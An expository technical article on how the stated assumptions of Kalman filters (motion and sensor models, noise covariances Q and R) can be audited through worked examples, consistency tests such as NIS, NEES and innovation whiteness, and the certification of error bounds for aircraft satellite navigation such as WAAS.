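# Stated modelling assumptions as a means of audit when learned estimators replace classical ones

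## State estimators and the assumptions they write down

A state estimator is an algorithm that uses noisy sensor readings to estimate a system's state, meaning quantities such as position and speed. Cars, aircraft and robots need one because no single sensor measures the whole state. A satellite receiver gives position with an error of several metres. An accelerometer gives acceleration, and a position calculated from acceleration alone drifts as small errors add up. The estimator combines these readings, weighting each according to how accurate the designer expects it to be.

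Classical estimators estimate a system's state from stated assumptions, which are written modelling claims that each give a value or a range. The best known is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. A learned estimator learns some or all of its computation from data, and many of the claims that a Kalman filter's designer has to write down are then not stated separately anywhere. This matters for judging whether a machine that uses the estimator is safe, because a reviewer can test a written claim without testing the whole machine.

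In Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles, the localization component estimates the vehicle's pose (position and orientation), velocity and acceleration. Autoware's *Localization component design* lists planning, control and perception as users of these estimates. By default, according to Autoware's *Localization*, the component matches a laser scan against a stored map, combines the vehicle's speed reading with data from an inertial measurement unit (accelerometers and gyroscopes in one housing), and fuses the two results in a Kalman filter. The drone autopilot PX4 runs a filter with 24 state variables, which include orientation, velocity, position, sensor biases, the local magnetic field and the wind, according to PX4's *Using the ECL EKF*. Many robots run the Kalman filter package that *State Estimation Nodes* describes for ROS, an open-source software framework for robots.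 *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), written for safety engineers, lists the hazards of a faulty filter in aircraft: position accuracy can fall from centimetres to thousands of feet, and an unmanned aircraft may fail to find its landing strip.

### The Kalman filter's equations

Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, start from two statements about the world, one about motion and one about sensing:

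xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ₋₁ + wₖ₋₁

zₖ = H xₖ + vₖ

Here xₖ is the true state at time step k, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly. The matrix A carries the state from one step to the next, u is a known control input such as throttle, and B gives its effect. The process noise w stands for whatever the motion model leaves out. The list of sensor readings is zₖ, H gives the readings that a state would produce without noise, and v is the sensor noise. Q and R are the covariance matrices of w and v. Each has the variance of each error on its diagonal, and its other entries describe how each pair of errors varies together.

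From these ingredients the filter repeats a cycle of two steps.

| Step | Equation | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | x̂⁻ₖ = A x̂ₖ₋₁ + B uₖ₋₁ | the expected state, before the new reading |
| Predict | P⁻ₖ = A Pₖ₋₁ Aᵀ + Q | the uncertainty of that prediction |
| Update | Kₖ = P⁻ₖ Hᵀ (H P⁻ₖ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ | the gain, or weight of the new reading |
| Update | x̂ₖ = x̂⁻ₖ + Kₖ (zₖ − H x̂⁻ₖ) | the corrected estimate |
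| Update | Pₖ = (I − Kₖ H) P⁻ₖ | the uncertainty after the correction |

A hat marks an estimate, and a raised minus sign marks a value from before the reading at step k. P is the covariance of the estimation error. A raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, the exponent −1 inverts it, and I is the identity matrix. The innovation, zₖ − H x̂⁻ₖ, is the sensor reading minus the estimator's prediction of it. The innovation's covariance is H P⁻ₖ Hᵀ + R, the expression inside the gain.

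A designer who uses these equations accepts the following assumptions:

- The motion model, A and B, describes how the state changes.
- The sensor model, H, describes what the sensors would read in each state.
- Q gives the size and correlation of the errors in the motion model.
- R does the same for the sensors.
- Both kinds of noise have zero mean, so no sensor reads consistently high or low.
- The noise is independent over time: an error now carries no information about the next one. Motion errors and sensor errors are also independent of each other.
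- The noise has a Gaussian (bell-curve) shape, in which large errors are very rare.

The filter also needs a starting estimate and a starting P. Cantone and Chirkis consider mistakes in these minor because P usually settles to reasonable values after a few cycles. When every assumption holds, no other estimator has a smaller error variance. If only the Gaussian assumption fails, the filter is still the best linear estimator, but a nonlinear one may do better.

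Most vehicles run an extended Kalman filter because real motion and sensors are seldom linear. The extended version approximates nonlinear relations with linear ones around the current estimate, so it adds the assumption that the approximation is close enough.

### One update in numbers

If a car's position along a straight road is the only state and a sensor measures it directly, then H = 1, the matrices become plain numbers, and the gain is K = P/(P + R), where P is the predicted variance. With P = 4 m² (a standard deviation of 2 m) and R = 1 m², the innovation variance is 4 + 1 = 5 m² and the gain is 4/5 = 0.8. The posterior variance, which is the variance reported after the update, is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8 m², a standard deviation of about 0.9 m. If the prediction was 100 m and the sensor reads 103 m, the innovation is 3 m and the estimate moves by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 m, to 102.4 m.

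The reported variance of 0.8 m² follows entirely from what the designer wrote down, and it would have been the same if the sensor had read 300 m instead of 103 m. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) point out in *Navigation Filter Best Practices* that the covariance in a linear filter does not depend on the measurements, so an engineer can compute the gains in advance and store them in a table.

Suppose the designer wrote R = 1 m² but the sensor's real noise variance is 4 m². For any gain, the real error variance after the update is (1 − K)²P + K²R, where R is the real noise variance. That gives 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.72 m², more than three times the reported figure. If the designer had written R = 4 m², the gain would have been 0.5 and the real and reported variances would both have been 2 m². The wrong R therefore makes the estimate somewhat worse and the stated uncertainty far too small. It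 also makes the variance of the innovations 8 m², where the filter's equations give 5 m². Consistency tests can detect such mismatches because they compare actual errors with the size the estimator reports.

### Where Q and R come from

Welch and Bishop note that engineers usually measure R before the filter goes into operation, by taking sample readings and computing their variance. Q is harder to determine because nobody can observe the process directly. Cantone and Chirkis say that in inertial navigation part of Q comes from the data sheets of the accelerometers and gyroscopes, but they also describe Q as the designer's confidence in the motion model. A small Q means high confidence.

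Cantone and Chirkis's experiments show the effect of misplaced confidence in a model. The model describes a stationary vehicle, but the real one creeps forward at about a tenth of a foot per second, and twenty noisy readings track it from 0.11 to 2.15 feet. With Q at 0.001, the estimate is smooth but drifts away from the truth. At 0.01 it is closer. At 0.1 it tracks the readings, and at 1 it matches them almost exactly, which leads Cantone and Chirkis to ask why one would have a filter at all. No value of Q corrects the model. The smooth estimate is probably the most dangerous of the four, because a person looking at it alone would see nothing wrong.

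Engineers also use Q to compensate for a poor model, and this often works. Welch and Bishop say that a simple model can give acceptable results if enough uncertainty is added through Q, and that tuning Q and R often improves performance whether or not the designer had a rational basis for the values. Kovacs, Stefanoni and colleagues compare three tuning strategies in *Evaluation of Optimal Covariance Models for EKF-based Wheeled Mobile Robot Localization*. A tuned Q is awkward to review, however. Its effect is easy to demonstrate, but the only reason for its value may be that it gave the best results on one set of test data, and no separate measurement exists to compare it with.

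### What makes an assumption auditable

An assumption is auditable when it has a physical meaning, a value, a source for that value and a known effect on the output. When such an assumption is stated, a reviewer can check, vary or revise it.

PX4's filter, for example, weights each satellite position by the accuracy the receiver reports. Some receivers overstate their accuracy, so the parameter EKF2_GPS_P_NOISE sets a floor under the reported position error. A reply in sofa03's forum thread *Why decrease EKF2_GPS_V_NOISE and EKF2_GPS_P_NOISE Parameters when using RTK GPS* explains that the default suits common receivers but is too large for one with RTK, a correction technique that brings satellite positioning down to centimetres. The *PX4 RTK Knowledge Base* from CTU MRS, a university drone group, accordingly prescribes 0.2 for one such system. The number has a clear meaning, as a minimum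 position error, and lowering it gives the satellite position more weight. An assessor would ask which test produced 0.2.

PX4 accepts satellite data only after the data have met a list of limits for a set period, ten seconds by default. The standard deviation of the horizontal position error must be below 3 m and that of the vertical error below 5 m, with at least six satellites in view. PX4's guidance on height is less specific: continuous use of a downward range finder may suit a vehicle that is certain to fly only over a near-flat surface. This is also a sensible stated assumption, but an assessor has to find out how steep "near-flat" may be before checking it.

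Because the effect is known, a reviewer can work backwards from a fault to its likely cause. Cantone and Chirkis provide a table for this. If the filter rejects every reading, they suspect that Q is too small or the rejection test is too strict. If the estimate follows the readings rather than the model, Q is probably too large. If the estimate is smooth but departs from the truth, the model may be missing a state, such as a force or sensor bias.

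Carpenter and D'Souza, whose handbook collects NASA's experience, write out the Kalman filter's assumptions as equations and add that these almost never hold in real navigation. Yet the handbook also reports that extended Kalman filters flew on well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions, and many others, with no failure attributed to the filter. This is probably partly because the engineers knew which assumptions were false and allowed for each. Real sensors have biases, so NASA's recommended practices include estimating the biases as extra states. The filter's straight-line approximation is poor when uncertainty is large, so the filter should be able to give readings less weight then. Tuning values may turn out wrong in flight, so controllers on the ground should be able to change them.

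Such allowances depend on someone checking the assumptions. In the handbook's foreword, the engineer Robert H. Bishop complains that users sometimes apply the filter without first analysing its error covariance thoroughly, which can leave them overconfident during operations. Some checks take little effort. To test the Gaussian assumption, Cantone and Chirkis plot ten readings on a chart where Gaussian data fall roughly on a straight line. In another experiment, the readings fall far from a line, and the two engineers doubt that the estimate would ever converge on the true value.

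### Who uses the assumptions

The developer builds the estimator and chooses the values. An independent assessor, from a separate department or an outside company, examines those choices. The regulator is a public authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, with the legal power to decide whether and how a product may operate. In the scalar example, the developer would write R = 1 m² and file the bench test that supports it. The assessor could repeat the test, or rerun the filter with R = 4 m² and see how much the output changes. If the noise turned out to be larger in some conditions, the regulator could require a larger R or forbid operation in those conditions.

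A safety standard is a published text that sets out what developers should do and what evidence they should keep. Standards bodies and industry groups write most of them, and a regulator may make one binding or accept compliance with it as evidence. Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or a body authorised to act for it, that a product meets stated requirements. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A stated assumption can be a premise in a safety case, with its own test report. If the premise later proves false, reviewers can find the conclusions that depend on it.

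### Why engineers replace classical estimators

Sometimes nobody can write the assumptions down well enough. The dynamics may be unknown, as for a legged robot on mud, or the noise may include frequent large errors that a covariance describes badly. In *Model-Free Neural Filtering*, Liu, Walker and Jain (2026) give strong nonlinearity, mismatched models and partly known dynamics as reasons for using neural networks. They compared six networks with four classical filters on five simulated systems. The classical filters had each system's equations and noise parameters, while the networks had only training data, by default 20,000 simulated trajectories of 100 steps each.

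In tracking a target from its direction alone, the best network had a typical error of 168, compared with 181 for the best classical filter. On a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, the best network had an error of 5.7, about twenty times the extended Kalman filter's 0.29. The comparison covered the accuracy of the estimates but not whether the stated uncertainties were right. Still, where good equations exist, accuracy alone is a weak reason to give them up.

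To use camera images directly in a Kalman filter, a designer would need a sensor model that predicts the brightness of every pixel from the vehicle's position, in any weather and with any traffic in view. Nobody can write that model by hand, so engineers commonly train a network for at least this part of the estimator.

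## How stated noise covariances are tested against data

In the scalar example, the stated R for the car's filter is 1 m², but the sensor's real noise variance is 4 m². A reviewer does not know the real variance, but usually has a log of the sensor readings and the filter's prediction of each one, and sometimes has a more accurate record of the car's position. These data allow several checks on the stated covariances, though each check can pass when the covariances are wrong.

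### Where R comes from

The manufacturer's data sheet is the quickest source for a noise covariance, and it typically gives a figure for a normal unit under normal conditions. A bench test measures the actual unit, but the variance of its readings combines fast random noise with slow drift, and only the fast noise fits the filter's assumption that errors are independent over time.

The Allan variance separates the two. The engineer cuts a long stationary recording into blocks of duration τ, averages the readings in each block, and computes

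σ²(τ) = ½ × mean of (ȳᵢ₊₁ − ȳᵢ)²

where ȳᵢ is the average of block i. For independent noise, σ²(τ) halves each time τ doubles. Where the curve flattens or rises, drift dominates, and the designer probably needs an extra bias state rather than a larger R. Engineers mostly use this method for accelerometers and gyroscopes. The noise of these sensors usually enters the filter through Q because their readings drive the motion prediction.

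Noise covariances measured in the laboratory may not hold in use. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (Chen, Biggie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of temperature changes that shift an inertial unit's biases. Similarly, a satellite receiver tested on an open roof is not exposed to the reflected signals it will receive between tall buildings. A designer could therefore state R = 1 m² in good faith, supported by a test report, and be wrong by a factor of four.

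### Normalised innovation squared

If ν is an innovation and S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R is its stated covariance, the normalised innovation squared (NIS) is

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

With one sensor, the normalised innovation squared (NIS) is ν²/S, the squared innovation divided by the variance that the filter states for it. Computing it requires no ground truth. If the filter's assumptions hold, NIS follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of readings in each update. This is the distribution of a sum of n squared independent standard Gaussian variables, and its mean is n.

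Over N independent updates, the average NIS should fall between these limits 95% of the time:

χ²(0.025; N·n) / N and χ²(0.975; N·n) / N

where χ²(p; d) is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability p. For 100 updates with one sensor, the limits are 74.2/100 and 129.6/100, or about 0.74 and 1.30.

In the example, the innovations have a variance of 8 m² but the filter's stated variance is 5 m², so the expected NIS is 8/5 = 1.6. An average of 1.6 over 100 updates fails the test, but the average varies from run to run, and this filter would pass about 8% of the time. With only 10 updates, the limits widen to about 0.32 and 2.05, and the filter would usually pass.

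An average above the upper limit means that the filter is overconfident, and one below the lower limit means that it is underconfident. Developers often average over many simulated runs. With real sensor data, according to *Weak in the NEES?* (2018), they average over time, which assumes that the innovations behave the same way throughout the recording. A reviewer should compute separate averages for motorway and city driving, because 0.5 on one and 1.5 on the other could average to the ideal value of 1.

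### Normalised estimation error squared

Where the true state x is available, a reviewer can test the estimate directly. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) is

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e, with e = x − x̂

For a single run, the chi-squared distribution has as many degrees of freedom as there are state variables. The acceptance limits have the same form as before. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) multiplies the average over N runs by N and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has N times as many degrees of freedom.

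In the example, the true error variance is 2.72 m² but the filter computes 0.8 m², so the mean NEES is 3.4, much further outside the limits than the mean NIS of 1.6. The mistake in R affects the NIS less because an innovation also contains the prediction error, whose variance is correct in this filter.

The 2.72 m² comes from (1 − K)²P + K²R, the scalar case of what Carpenter and D'Souza call Joseph's formula. The filter's shorter formula, (1 − K)P, is right only when the gain is optimal and the stated covariances are true. A reviewer who suspects that the true R has a particular value can use Joseph's formula to calculate the error variance that value would produce, without another experiment.

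The true state has to come from a simulation or from a more accurate external system. A simulator also needs a sensor noise variance, and if the developer copies the filter's R = 1 m² into it, the mean NEES will be 1 and the filter will pass. That result is evidence that the programmers implemented the equations correctly, but it provides no evidence about the real sensor's noise.

### Whiteness of the innovations

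If the model and covariances are right, successive innovations are uncorrelated, or "white". When one innovation helps to predict the next, the filter has left information unused. Mehra (1970), in *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering*, gave a correlation test for whether a filter works optimally. For one sensor, the statistic that Ala, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Physics constrained learning of stochastic characteristics*, use for vehicles is

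ρ(j) = Σ νₖ νₖ₊ⱼ / √(Σ νₖ² × Σ νₖ₊ⱼ²)

where j is the number of steps between the two innovations. For white innovations, about 95% of values lie within ±1.96/√N, which is ±0.20 for 100 readings.

Applying this to the car requires its filter to run continuously instead of making isolated updates. Suppose the car's motion departs from the model by random steps of variance 3.2 m², and the filter correctly states Q = 3.2 m². Adding Q raises the stated variance from 0.8 m² back to 4 m² before each reading. The wrong R now causes more error because the excess error from each update carries over into the next. The real predicted variance settles at 6 m², the innovation variance at 10 m² and the mean NIS at 2. Successive innovations have a correlation of −0.20 because the filter moves too far toward each noisy reading, and the next reading tends to move it back.

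### How an inflated Q hides a wrong R

Chen, Biggie and colleagues describe a simple way to tune a filter by hand. Engineers measure R in the laboratory, hold it fixed, and adjust Q until the filter passes its consistency tests. If the car's developer keeps R at 1 m² and relies on NIS alone, they have to raise Q from 3.2 to about 8.6 m².

| Stated Q and R (m²) | Mean NIS | Correlation of successive innovations | Reported error variance (m²) | Real error variance (m²) |
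|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 and 4 (both true) | 1.0 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3.2 and 1 | 2.0 | −0.20 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 8.6 and 1 | 1.0 | −0.28 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

The tuning corrected the NIS average but made the estimate worse. The reported variance is still little more than a quarter of the actual variance. With 100 readings, the whiteness test would usually detect the fault, since an autocorrelation of −0.28 is outside its limits.

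Checking only the size of the innovations cannot separate a wrong Q from a wrong R, because the innovation variance is the sum of R and the predicted variance, which depends on Q. An innovation variance of 8 m² fits equally well with either a predicted variance of 4 m² and R = 4 m², or a predicted variance of 7 m² and R = 1 m².

Wrong noise covariances can pass a consistency test even when ground truth is available. Chen, Heckman and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning*, studied a particle moving along a line, with a true process noise intensity of 1 and measurement noise of 0.1. They calculated the mean NEES for many other pairs of values and found a curve of wrong pairs within 0.005 of the ideal value of 2. The curve moved when they changed the time step, and the curves for five different time steps all crossed at the true pair. A reviewer can use this on logged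 data by rerunning the filter on every second or every fifth reading, since a wrong pair that passed at the original rate may well fail at a lower one.

The variance of the normalized innovation squared (NIS) can reveal errors in the stated noise covariances that its mean does not. In the 2023 paper's example of an object moving in a plane, the true noise values are 1 and 2 for the motion and 0.2 and 0.1 for the sensor. A filter that assumed 0.855 and 3.0 for the motion and 0.122 and 0.294 for the sensor had the correct mean NIS of 2, but not the correct variance. NASA's *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-Squared Statistic*, on the satellites Aqua and Aura, also uses the distribution of the statistic to judge a covariance.

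Engineers also inflate Q deliberately to cover errors in the motion model. *Adaptive and Dynamically Constrained Process Noise Estimation for Orbit Determination* (2019) lists forces on a spacecraft that nobody can model perfectly, such as atmospheric drag and the pressure of sunlight, and adds that onboard computers often run simplified models. Q has to cover all these errors, so its value becomes a margin for whatever the model omits and no longer describes any physical noise. A documented margin is still a stated assumption, and often a sensible one, but a reviewer cannot easily tell which new conditions it would cover. Q also describes errors that are independent from one moment to the next, although drag acts in much the same direction for long periods.

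Carpenter and D'Souza warn that if engineers choose Q without regard for the dynamics, for example as a diagonal matrix of tuned values, any change in the time step invalidates the tuning. One alternative in their handbook is to state the noise intensity per unit of time and calculate Q from it for each step. The stated intensity then has a physical unit and remains valid when the software runs at a different rate.

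### Estimating Q and R from innovations

Engineers can also estimate the covariances from the innovations. Zhang, Sidoti and colleagues (2020), in *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering*, group the methods into four families:

- Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible values and update their probabilities as readings arrive.
- Maximum likelihood methods look for the Q and R that make the recorded innovations most probable.
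- Covariance matching compares the measured covariance of the innovations with the stated one, and raises Q if the innovations are too large. Nobody has proved that it converges, and on the car it would lead to the bottom row of the table.
- Correlation methods, including Mehra's, also use the covariance between innovations at different times.

The correlations add enough information to recover all three variances correctly in the car's case. The innovation variance is P + R = 10 m², where P is now the real predicted variance. The gain K is 0.8, and the covariance between successive innovations is P − K × 10 = −2 m², so P = 6 m² and R = 4 m². Since P has settled, it must equal (1 − K)²P + K²R + Q, which gives Q = 3.2 m².

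More data does not always help determine the noise covariances. Zhang and colleagues describe a system with two states that evolve separately and a sensor that measures only one of them. There are three unknown variances but only two independent equations, because noise in the unmeasured state never reaches the sensor. Another of their examples has three states and two sensors, and the data give eight independent equations for nine unknowns. That second problem becomes solvable if the engineer assumes that the motion errors of different states are uncorrelated. The engineer should write down this assumption too, and a reviewer should ask for it whenever a developer presents estimated covariances.

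The noise may also change during operation. Kim, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *A Single-Pass Noise Covariance Estimation Algorithm in Nonswitching Multiple-Model Adaptive Kalman Filters*, estimate covariances that occasionally jump by an unknown amount, and Ala and colleagues train a neural network to predict Q and R from recent measurements. Whatever the method, a reviewer should test the result on recordings the developer did not use for estimation, because the method has already made the innovations fit on the original recordings.

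### Varying Q and R

In a sensitivity analysis, a reviewer reruns the filter with other plausible covariances and observes how the output changes. For a single update with a predicted variance of 4 m² and a true R of 4 m², the results are:

| Stated R (m²) | Reported error variance (m²) | Real error variance (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 2.72 |

Stating R four times too small or four times too large raises the standard deviation of the real error by the same modest amount, from 1.41 to 1.65 m. A test of accuracy alone could easily miss either mistake. The reported uncertainty changes far more, and only the small R makes the filter overconfident. When the correct value is uncertain, a larger R is usually safer, although it makes the filter slower to correct a bad prediction.

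The reviewer then checks whether the change affects what the vehicle does. Suppose the car must slow down whenever the reported standard deviation exceeds 1.2 m. With R = 1 m², the reported standard deviation is 0.89 m and the car continues at full speed. With R = 4 m², it is 1.41 m and the car slows down. Because the decision depends on R, the value of R needs strong evidence. If both values led to the same decision, a data sheet might be enough.

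For spacecraft, Lee, Yee and Oza (1995) examined how the process noise level changes the errors from the motion model and from the measurements, and derived tuning guidelines from the results. Such sensitivity analysis may have become less common since. In the foreword to Carpenter and D'Souza's handbook, Bishop calls tuning "largely an art form" and writes that many of the Apollo and Shuttle engineers' tools, including sensitivity analysis, seem to have been lost.

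### Rejected readings and rare errors

Many filters also compute NIS for each reading as it arrives and skip the reading if its NIS exceeds a limit. Cantone and Chirkis give a limit of about 12 for two independent measurements, which rejects 0.27% of valid readings. With a single sensor, the equivalent limit is 9. The 103 m reading in the scalar example has a NIS of 3²/5 = 1.8, so the filter accepts it, but it would skip a reading of 300 m, which would have a NIS of 8,000. Carpenter and D'Souza consider such a test essential in an extended Kalman filter, because a very large innovation would invalidate the filter's linear approximation.

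The limit is another stated assumption, and it can be too small or too large. When Cantone and Chirkis set it at one standard deviation, their filter accepted only four of ten valid readings. An incomplete model is more dangerous than a badly set limit. If the model omits a force, the predictions drift away from the truth and the innovations grow until the filter rejects every reading and the estimate continues without correction. Cantone and Chirkis give the example of a satellite whose filter does not model the extra drag when the atmosphere expands. A log of only the accepted readings could look normal throughout, so a reviewer also needs the rejected ones. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend that operators be able to override the test for each type of measurement, so that they can make the filter accept or reject readings.

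An acceptable mean NIS is also weak evidence against rare large errors. Suppose that the car's filter has the right covariances, with S = 5 m², but one reading in 10,000 has an extra error of 20 m. This raises the expected mean NIS from 1 to only 1.008, which is within the 95% limits of about 0.97 and 1.03 for 10,000 updates. A log of 100 updates would probably not contain such an error. Under the Gaussian assumption, an innovation of this size would practically never occur. For this reason, satellite navigation for aircraft needs separate evidence that bounds rare errors.

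### The hazards of a faulty filter

These checks concern the numbers inside the filter. A safety engineer also has to consider what a fault would do to the vehicle. Cantone and Chirkis, who wrote their note for the US Navy, list seven hazards. Besides the loss of position accuracy and the unmanned aircraft that cannot find its landing strip, they are:

- The navigation system supplies no position, velocity or time.
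- Clocks agree only to the second instead of to the millionth of a second.
- The aircraft cannot land in poor visibility at places without a landing system.
- Flights across the continental United States need longer routes, more planning and more fuel.
- Weapons miss their targets by more.

Mitigations for filter failure include restarting the filter in the air, using an instrument landing system and relying on what the pilot can see. Some causes of failure have nothing to do with Q or R. Rounding errors, for example, can gradually make the covariance matrix asymmetric until it contains negative variances, and the filter may then crash.

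Most of the seven hazards involve navigation data that are missing or much less accurate than usual. The filter with R = 1 m² instead keeps supplying a plausible position with far too small an uncertainty, and other parts of the vehicle may act on both. The list has no separate entry for this, and a safety engineer who uses it should probably add one.

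## How satellite navigation for aircraft certifies an error bound

A filter can have a normal average NIS even if one reading in 10,000 has an extra 20 m error. Such an error could crash an aircraft descending through cloud, so aviation authorities want evidence about errors much rarer than one in 10,000. For satellite navigation, that evidence consists largely of stated assumptions about errors, and this is probably the most developed case of regulators relying on such assumptions.

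An approach procedure called LPV-200 uses satellite signals to guide an aircraft down to 200 feet above the runway, where the pilot must see the runway or climb away. The largest position error the procedure can tolerate, called the alert limit, is 35 m vertically and 40 m horizontally. Since a receiver cannot measure its actual error, it computes a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed in no more than about one approach in 10 million. The aircraft may use the guidance only while the protection level is below the alert limit. Aviation engineers call an error larger than the protection level "hazardously misleading information" because the pilot has no sign that anything is wrong.

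### From range errors to a protection level

A satellite receiver measures its distance, or range, to each satellite from the travel time of a signal. Each range has an error, and the first step is to state how large it may be. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a group of American and European specialists, adds three variances in its reference algorithm for aircraft receivers:

σᵢ² = σ²(satellite) + σ²(troposphere) + σ²(receiver)

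The first term covers errors in the satellite's clock and broadcast orbit, the second covers delay in the lower atmosphere, and the third covers receiver noise and reflected signals. A reviewer can challenge each term separately. In the group's worked example, a satellite 5.5° above the horizon has variances of 0.56, 1.27 and 1.45 m² respectively, which give a standard deviation of 1.8 m. A satellite at 71° has a standard deviation of 0.9 m because its signal crosses less air and is less prone to reflections.

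Real range errors are not exactly Gaussian, so σᵢ has to describe an overbound, a simple distribution at least as pessimistic as the real one. Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, explain the usual definition. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, then

F(x) of the overbound ≥ F(x) of the real errors, for x ≤ 0

F(x) of the overbound ≤ F(x) of the real errors, for x > 0

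The overbound gives large errors on either side of zero at least as much probability as they really have. A position error is a weighted sum of range errors. If the range errors are independent, and their real distributions and overbounds are all symmetric about zero with a single peak, then the same weighted sum of the overbounds is an overbound for the position error, whatever the weights.

Trilles and colleagues warn that range errors can each stay within their own one-in-10-million limits while their sum exceeds its limit too often. Suppose that a range error is zero 99.9% of the time and otherwise +5 m or −5 m with equal chance, and that a designer models it as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m. The error never exceeds that Gaussian's limit of 5.33 m. For the sum of two such errors, the Gaussian limit is 7.5 m, but the sum reaches +10 m or −10 m with a total probability of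 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the allowed risk. The designer's Gaussian does not meet the full definition of an overbound, because it gives errors of 5 m far too little probability.

Range errors can also have a constant bias. To account for this, engineers use a pair of overbounds, one shifted left and one right by the largest bias they expect, and add the effect of that bias to the protection level.

The vertical protection level (VPL), without biases, is

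VPL = K σᵥ, with σᵥ² = Σ sᵢ² σᵢ²

where sᵢ is the vertical error that results from a 1 m error in range i. It depends on where the satellites are in the sky and how heavily the receiver weights each one. K is 5.33 because a Gaussian variable lies more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero with a probability of 10⁻⁷.

*Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) gives the following values for a user with eight satellites in view. The contributions to the variance can be calculated from them.

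| Satellite | σᵢ (m) | sᵢ | sᵢ²σᵢ² (m²) | sᵢ without satellite 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.595 | 1.94 | 0.451 |
| 5 | 10.10 | 0.258 | 6.79 | 0.437 |
| 6 | 2.32 | 0.162 | 0.14 | 2.005 |
| 8 | 3.74 | 1.000 | 13.99 | none |
| 9 | 2.03 | −1.928 | 15.32 | −3.087 |
| 15 | 6.89 | −0.015 | 0.01 | 0.174 |
| 21 | 4.83 | 0.066 | 0.10 | −0.003 |
| 122 | 6.19 | −0.139 | 0.74 | 0.022 |

The contributions add up to 39.0 m², so σᵥ is 6.25 m and the VPL is 5.33 × 6.25 = 33.3 m. This is below the 35 m alert limit, so LPV-200 is available. If a reviewer increased every σᵢ by 10%, the weights would stay the same, but the VPL would rise to 36.6 m and the aircraft could not use the procedure. Losing satellite 8 raises the VPL to 48.6 m, which is acceptable only for a less demanding approach with an alert limit of 50 m.

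These protection levels are much larger than typical errors. LPV-200 also requires the vertical error to be below 4 m for 95% of the time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded that its own system meets this requirement whenever the vertical protection level (VPL) is below 35 m, because the VPL mainly reflects rare faults.

### The WAAS Integrity Performance Panel

The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) uses receivers at precisely surveyed sites to measure errors in GPS signals, then broadcasts corrections and error bounds to aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's earlier landing aids were fairly simple and each served a small area, whereas one fault in WAAS could affect aircraft across the country.

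In late 1999, concerns arose about the design of WAAS and its developers' plan for proving it safe. The FAA responded by forming the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel, which first met in early 2000. Its members came from the FAA, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Stanford University and companies such as Raytheon. Over the next two years, the panel changed several components that had not been satisfactorily shown to have the required integrity. WAAS entered service in July 2003.

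The panel interpreted the 10⁻⁷ requirement as a limit on each approach, even at the worst time and place where WAAS offers the service. Low risk at one airport or time of day therefore cannot offset high risk at another. Averaging the risk would hide such differences, just as averaging a filter's NIS can.

The panel allowed some averaging, but only over conditions that are infrequent, unpredictable and impossible to observe. Storms in the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles that delays satellite signals, are certain to happen occasionally, so WAAS must meet the limit during a storm. Its designers may take the rarity of storms into account only for the short period between the start of a storm and its detection by WAAS.

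Walter and colleagues consider threat models the panel's most important lesson and the thing the original design most lacked. A threat model gives the nature, size and likelihood of each fault or condition that could make the true error exceed its bound. The panel's list covers the satellites, the atmosphere, the reference receivers, the master stations and the user's equipment, as well as errors that WAAS itself could introduce. In one listed fault, two parts of a satellite's signal drift apart. Engineers had seen this on WAAS's own satellites but never on the main GPS signal. The list cannot cover every conceivable event, so the panel left out those that were physically impossible or extremely improbable, but a reviewer can see which events it included.

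Designers of satellite correction systems outside aviation typically assume there is no fault until a check fails. The panel instead required WAAS's designers to assume that a fault may be present but just too small for the monitors to detect. This is one reason WAAS broadcasts bounds about three times larger than its normal errors.

Good position estimates can also conceal a fault. In the example above, a 25 m error in the range to satellite 6 moves the vertical position by only 4 m, well within the VPL of 33.3 m. The same fault would cause a 50 m vertical error for a user who loses satellite 8. Walter and colleagues repeated the test with 3,724 satellite geometries, each with an error chosen to cause a 50 m bias after the loss of certain satellites. The results looked safe with all satellites in use, because every position error was below its protection level, but the same faults were dangerous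 with the smaller sets.

A check on the ranges would have caught the fault in satellite 6, since 25 m is more than ten times that satellite's stated standard deviation. A test of the final output covers only the satellite combinations that happened to occur, which is a strong reason to audit the assumptions separately.

### The tails of the error distribution

Walter and colleagues illustrate why a plot of ordinary data is poor evidence about rare errors. They drew 2,900 points from a Gaussian with a variance of 1 and 100 from one with a variance of 4. The result looks Gaussian in the middle and has a few outliers, much like the panel's real data. Such mixtures arise when conditions change, for example when reflections from nearby buildings become stronger for a while.

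An engineer who fitted a single Gaussian to all 3,000 points would find a variance of about 1.1 and set the one-in-10-million limit at 5.6. The real probability of exceeding 5.6 is about 1.7 in 10,000, or 1,700 times the intended probability. About six in ten samples of this size would contain no point beyond the limit, so the engineer would often see no sign of the error.

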